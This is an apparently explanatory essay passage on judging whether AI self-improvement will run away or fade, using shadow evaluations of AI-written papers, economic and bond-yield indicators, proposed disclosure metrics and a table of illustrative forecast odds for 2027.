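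To test whether better software around the model would have helped, the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. Most of the same failures recurred, though this agent used its whole budget in about two days.

The median collaborator had given the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. To see how much two rejections should move a forecaster, suppose, with invented numbers, that each paper has a 45% chance under the runaway model and a 15% chance under the fading model. Two rejections then favour the fading model by 2.4 to 1 if the papers' outcomes are independent, and by 1.5 to 1 if the papers would have succeeded or failed together. Two acceptances would have favoured the runaway model by between 3 to 1 and 9 to 1.

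The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already worked out their own answers to the questions. Kirgis and colleagues also say that members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the test. Those doubts would also make an acceptance in one of their future tests unusually persuasive. The team couldn't use Anthropic's strongest models because Anthropic had restricted what Claude Fable 5 can do in AI research.

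They may also have tested an ability that the loop doesn't need. Much progress in AI comes from raising a known score, which agents already do well. The AI reviewers rejected nearly every draft and found many of the faults that the human experts found. If AI can recognise bad research reliably, companies could use its verdicts to train agents, and the weakness might not last. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell from them whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

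### What the economy can reveal

Economists have looked for earlier signs in national accounts and bond markets. In William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), growth accelerates if computing can easily replace other inputs such as labour, because computing takes over more of production as it gets cheaper and its share of national income rises. If it can't replace them easily, the inputs that remain scarce take most of the income and hold growth back. Nordhaus checked whether capital's share of income was rising, whether information technology made up more of the capital stock and whether productivity growth was speeding up. Most of these signs were absent, and the few trends consistent with acceleration were so slow that he put it roughly a century off.

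His tests are good at showing whether AI has already transformed the economy but poor at giving early warning. In the loop model, AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while changing little elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a point a year. American productivity growth varies by a point or more from year to year for other reasons. With that much variation, one year of data on a half-point difference would favor one model over its rival by only about 1.1 to 1.

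Interest rates should respond sooner, because they depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. (Halperin also worked on the loop estimate.) People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers therefore have to offer savers more, and long-term interest rates after inflation should rise whichever kind of transformation people expect. A standard formula is

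real interest rate = impatience + expected growth / willingness to shift spending over time

If people's willingness to shift spending between years (the elasticity of intertemporal substitution) is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the real interest rate. In "Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates", Chow, Halperin and Mazlish found that real rates have historically been higher where people expected faster growth. They took the modest long-term rates of the time as a sign that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon.

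A small probability of an extraordinary event barely affects bond prices. Suppose a 30-year bond is worth nothing to its owner if such an event leaves them dead or extremely rich. If investors give that outcome a probability p, the bond loses at most a fraction p of its value, and its annual yield rises by at most −ln(1 − p)/30.

| Investors' chance of a transformation within 30 years | Largest rise in the 30-year yield, in percentage points |
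| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

A rise of 0.35 points would be easy to miss among the effects of government borrowing and central-bank policy. Today's yields can therefore be evidence against a widespread belief among investors that transformation is nearly certain, but they barely help distinguish belief in a 10% chance from belief in none. People who fear that AI will take their wages may also save more, which would push rates down. Yields reflect what investors believe, so they help a forecaster choose between models only if investors know something the forecaster doesn't.

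*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means investors came to expect slower growth in consumption or gave less probability to extreme outcomes, good or bad. Either reading counts against the view that those releases were signs of approaching explosive growth, but there were only a few releases, and other news also moves bond yields.

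### Two lists of indicators

Early in 2025 Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, described the slowest and fastest futures he found believable. His *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025) lists the public signs that should differ between them. He thought that if AGI was only a few years away, many of the signs should show major progress in 2025 and nearly all of them should in 2026. Even in his fast scenario, he struggled to imagine AGI before the end of 2028.

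Some of his signs fit both futures. His slow scenario included increasingly impressive scores on mathematics and on RE-Bench, so AI's success with open mathematical problems doesn't count against it. It also had AI making researchers at AI companies about twice as fast, which is close to what METR found at Anthropic. But he expected agents to disappoint in the slow scenario, and the rapid spread of coding agents is evidence against that part.

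The best signs for telling the scenarios apart are how well AI does work without clear right answers and how well it learns on the job. Newman thought that AGI within three or four years would need at least one breakthrough a year as big as the arrival of reasoning models, including one that lets AI learn continually. The shadow evaluations suggest that agents still do badly on open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues also cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and were no better at it after 30 attempts. If a runaway needs continual learning by the end of 2027, the absence of continual learning at that point would be real evidence for the fading model, but it would be weak evidence if an AI company can run the research loop without it.

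Newman suspected that the most important sign, how much AI speeds up AI research, might never be visible from outside AI companies. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who formerly advised Coefficient Giving, has proposed ways to make it visible. *Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, summarises her proposals.

She would ask what share of code changes AI both writes and reviews, rather than what share of code it writes. This matters because The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose that writing code takes 60% of an engineer's time and reviewing it takes 40%. If AI makes the writing instantaneous, the engineer gets only 2.5 times as much done. Under the fading model, people keep doing steps like review for years, while the runaway model holds only if AI takes them over.

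Cotra also wants companies to publish their best internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. Companies now mostly announce scores when they release a model, so one could be well into a runaway before outsiders saw any sign. She wants many more randomised trials of how much AI helps, including trials that companies run on their own products, because METR's two trials so far point in opposite directions and the later one had methodological problems.

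Companies may refuse to share such figures. They could give the figures to a third party that publishes only an industry average, but Cotra doubts this would hide much, because there are so few companies. She is also sceptical of confidential reports to a government agency, because a small agency might not be able to interpret the data quickly enough or convince anyone else.

### What model builders can publish

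People who build long-range models can make them easier to test without waiting for better data. A model that produces only a date for AGI can't be checked until that date, but most models contain quantities that can be measured now. Cunningham and colleagues' formula, for example, breaks an argument about the future into three present-day numbers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds other quantities to measure, including how well improvements carry over into the next system, how long each development cycle takes and how quickly further progress gets harder.

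Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey that could settle part of the dispute over how much computing power limits AI research. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra researchers achieve little without extra computing power, automated researchers will probably hit the same limit, weakening the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Managers' guesses are unreliable, though. Randomly giving some teams more staff or computing power would provide much better evidence, but it would cost much more than a survey.

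Each model should come with predictions that name the measurement, the organisation that will make it, the date and a probability. Its builder should fix the parameter values on the day of publication and keep scoring that version after releasing a new one.

The predictions should also cover several rates of growth in computing power. A fading loop can go fast while chips and staff are growing quickly but slows down when they stop growing, whereas a runaway loop keeps accelerating. A chip shortage or an agreed slowdown could therefore separate the models better than another year of growth, provided that companies still let AI do research during that time.

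The table sketches what two such builders might publish about the end of 2027. The chances are invented, except those in the top row, which follow from METR's margin of error and the two predictions assumed earlier. Several results would share a cause, so multiplying the ratios would overstate the evidence.

| Result by the end of 2027 | Latest reading | Chance under runaway model | Chance under fading model | If it happens | If it doesn't |
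| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR puts Anthropic's pace above 2.5 times the old baseline | About 1.9 | 80% | 15% | 5 to 1 for runaway | 4 to 1 for fading |
| A laboratory spends over half its research budget on running AI | Unpublished | 40% | 5% | 8 to 1 for runaway | 1.6 to 1 for fading |
| Claude leads over 75% of Anthropic's research | 26% | 80% | 50% | 1.6 to 1 for runaway | 2.5 to 1 for fading |
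| AI writes and reviews most code changes at a laboratory | Unpublished | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 for runaway | 2 to 1 for fading |
| Original authors accept an agent's paper in the next shadow evaluation | Two rejections | 45% | 15% | 3 to 1 for runaway | 1.5 to 1 for fading |
| A new technique lets AI learn continually | None evident | 50% | 15% | 3.3 to 1 for runaway | 1.7 to 1 for fading |
| US productivity grows by at least 3% in a year | No clear effect of AI | 20% | 15% | 1.3 to 1 for runaway | 1.1 to 1 for fading |
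| 30-year real yields rise by two points | Fell after AI releases in 2023 and 2024 | 10% | 3% | 3.3 to 1 for runaway | 1.1 to 1 for fading |
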